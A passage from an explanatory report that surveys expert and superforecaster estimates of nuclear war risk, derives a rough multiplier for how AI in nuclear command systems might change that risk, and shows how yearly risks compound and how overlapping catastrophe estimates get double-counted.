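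| | | 41 superforecasters | 1% |
| | | 401 members of the US public | 10% |

The definitions differ widely. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, 80 times the threshold in the 2024 study. In the 2005 survey, one small bomb would have counted. No attack happened in the ten years after that survey, which is weak evidence against an estimate of 20%.

The superforecasters' estimates are also noisy. Spread evenly over the years, their 2024 estimate is about 0.05% a year for a war that kills at least 10 million people, and their 2022 estimate is about 0.06% a year for one that kills at least 800 million. Any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the larger war can't be more likely. Different people answered at different times, so nobody contradicted themselves, but small differences between surveys mean little.

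Experts also disagreed widely with one another. In the 2024 study, the middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next six months, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to 20-year forecasts. The experts came largely from the United States, western Europe and South Asia, with very few from Russia, China or the Koreas.

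Later work has added few independent estimates. An article on the Belfer Center's website repeats the 5% median, but it uses the same two-part survey, so it doesn't confirm the result. The Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives about 0.092% a year, from an early version of the study that pooled 117 experts and 43 superforecasters. Over 21 years that adds up to 1.9%, which is between the two groups' medians.

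The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a separate pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and experts agree about nuclear use and the escalation that might follow. It also uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to explain why small probabilities matter. The hawks among Kennedy's advisers preferred whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to keep that risk as low as possible. The choice between these approaches therefore depended heavily on how small the risk was.

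### Whether anyone measured the interactions

None of these projects observed an interaction between AI and nuclear war, and only one gave numerical estimates for several interactions. Willis and colleagues name interactions among the hazards as one of four factors that change the overall risk, and list nuclear war and climate change among the risks that AI amplifies. They don't estimate how much AI amplifies these risks, and their assessments focus on each hazard's direct effects.

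In a 2022 project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, skilled forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would put neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know about it by 2038. The figure for China was 15%. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, explain that much of the uncertainty was about whether the public would find out. One forecaster thought American adoption was 60% likely but gave only a 35% chance that it would become public. The forecasters put the chance that China would abandon its no-first-use pledge at 5%, but nobody asked them how adopting AI would change that chance, so the project gives no multiplier for AI's effect.

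Williams and colleagues came closest in their 2024 nuclear study, when they asked how the risk would change if the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a way to assess AI in nuclear command and stopped using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. No one expected it to raise the risk, though 22% of experts expected no effect.

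Turned around, these answers give a rough multiplier for the AI that the agreement would stop:

*m* = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for experts, and *m* = 1 / 0.93 = 1.08 for superforecasters

This multiplier does not measure the effect of AI in general, because safer uses, such as some kinds of early warning, could continue under an agreement, and the agreement might also calm relations in ways that have little to do with software. The middle half of the experts' answers would give multipliers from 1.04 to 1.67. These are still the best available estimates of how much specialists think AI in nuclear command affects the risk.

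For that question, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what the agreement itself would cause, but they did not do this when they asked about events. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would multiply their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if they learned that the invasion would happen. Part of that increase comes from the danger of the invasion itself, and part from what it would reveal about the rivalry between China and the United States.

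Participants in the study also considered whether their forecasts would change if missile submarines became easier to detect, as some people expect AI to make them. The median participant would not have changed the forecast. This is surprising because much of deterrence theory depends on submarines staying hidden. Participants may have expected navies to adapt, or thought that easier detection would start few wars.

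No published estimate covers AI, nuclear war and climate catastrophe together. Mach and colleagues estimated how climate affects conflict, but their study did not cover nuclear conflict or AI.

### A small yearly risk over 30 years

Small yearly risks add up in the same way as the risk per turn in a wargame. With a yearly risk of *p* and a multiplier of *m* for AI, the chance of at least one nuclear war in *n* years is

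1 − (1 − *m* × *p*)^*n*

Suppose the risk without AI is 0.5% a year, or 14% over 30 years. If AI multiplies the yearly risk by 1.2, the 30-year risk rises to 16.5%, and if by 0.9, it falls to 12.7%. The table also includes two lower starting risks, which roughly match the superforecasters' and the experts' answers in the 2024 study.

| Yearly risk without AI | 30 years, AI multiplies risk by 0.9 | 30 years, no effect | 30 years, AI multiplies risk by 1.2 |
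|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.25% (experts) | 6.5% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.5% (assumed) | 12.7% | 14.0% | 16.5% |

The starting estimate changes the result far more than AI does. The risk is much lower with the superforecasters' figure and harmful AI than with the experts' figure and helpful AI. But AI's effect is not small in absolute terms. In the last row, the gap between harmful and helpful AI is almost 4 percentage points, or about one extra war for every 26 periods of 30 years.

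The formula assumes that AI has the same effect every year, which is unlikely. If AI had no effect for ten years and then multiplied the yearly risk by 1.2 for the next 20, the total risk over the 30 years would be 15.7%. A single crisis could also change the yearly risk more than AI would, as the figure of 2.3 for Taiwan suggests.

### Counting one war twice

It is tempting to add up separate estimates for nuclear war, AI and climate change to get a total. This goes wrong when one event belongs to more than one category. For two categories, the correct sum is

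P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose one report puts the chance of nuclear war over 30 years at 14%. A second puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, including 2 percentage points for nuclear wars that AI helped to start. A third puts the chance of a climate catastrophe at 3%, including 1 point for nuclear war over food or water. Adding the three estimates gives 22%, but this counts those 3 points twice, because the first estimate already includes every nuclear war. The total is 19% if there is no other overlap.

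In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The median nuclear expert gave 8% for a nuclear catastrophe. These add up to 20%, the same as the experts' median for a catastrophe of any kind, including pandemics. Overlap between the risks could explain this, but different groups of experts answered the questions, so their estimates didn't have to be consistent.

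Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and leave nuclear wars started by AI out of both estimates, which would make the total too low. A nuclear specialist may see these wars as a problem for AI researchers, while an AI researcher may see them as ordinary nuclear wars. To avoid both mistakes, a survey could ask for the chance of nuclear war first and then for the share of those wars that would not have happened without AI.

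Measures that reduce risk can overlap in the same way. In the 2024 study, Williams and colleagues asked about five policies besides the agreement on AI, including a secure hotline between all nuclear-armed states and reviews of safeguards against accidental launch. The experts' median estimates of the risk reduction from each of the six policies add up to 94%, but their median estimate for all six together was only 50%, presumably because a hotline and a safeguards review would prevent some of the same wars. Superforecasters saw less overlap. Their estimates for the separate policies add up to 43%, and their estimate for all six together was 42%.
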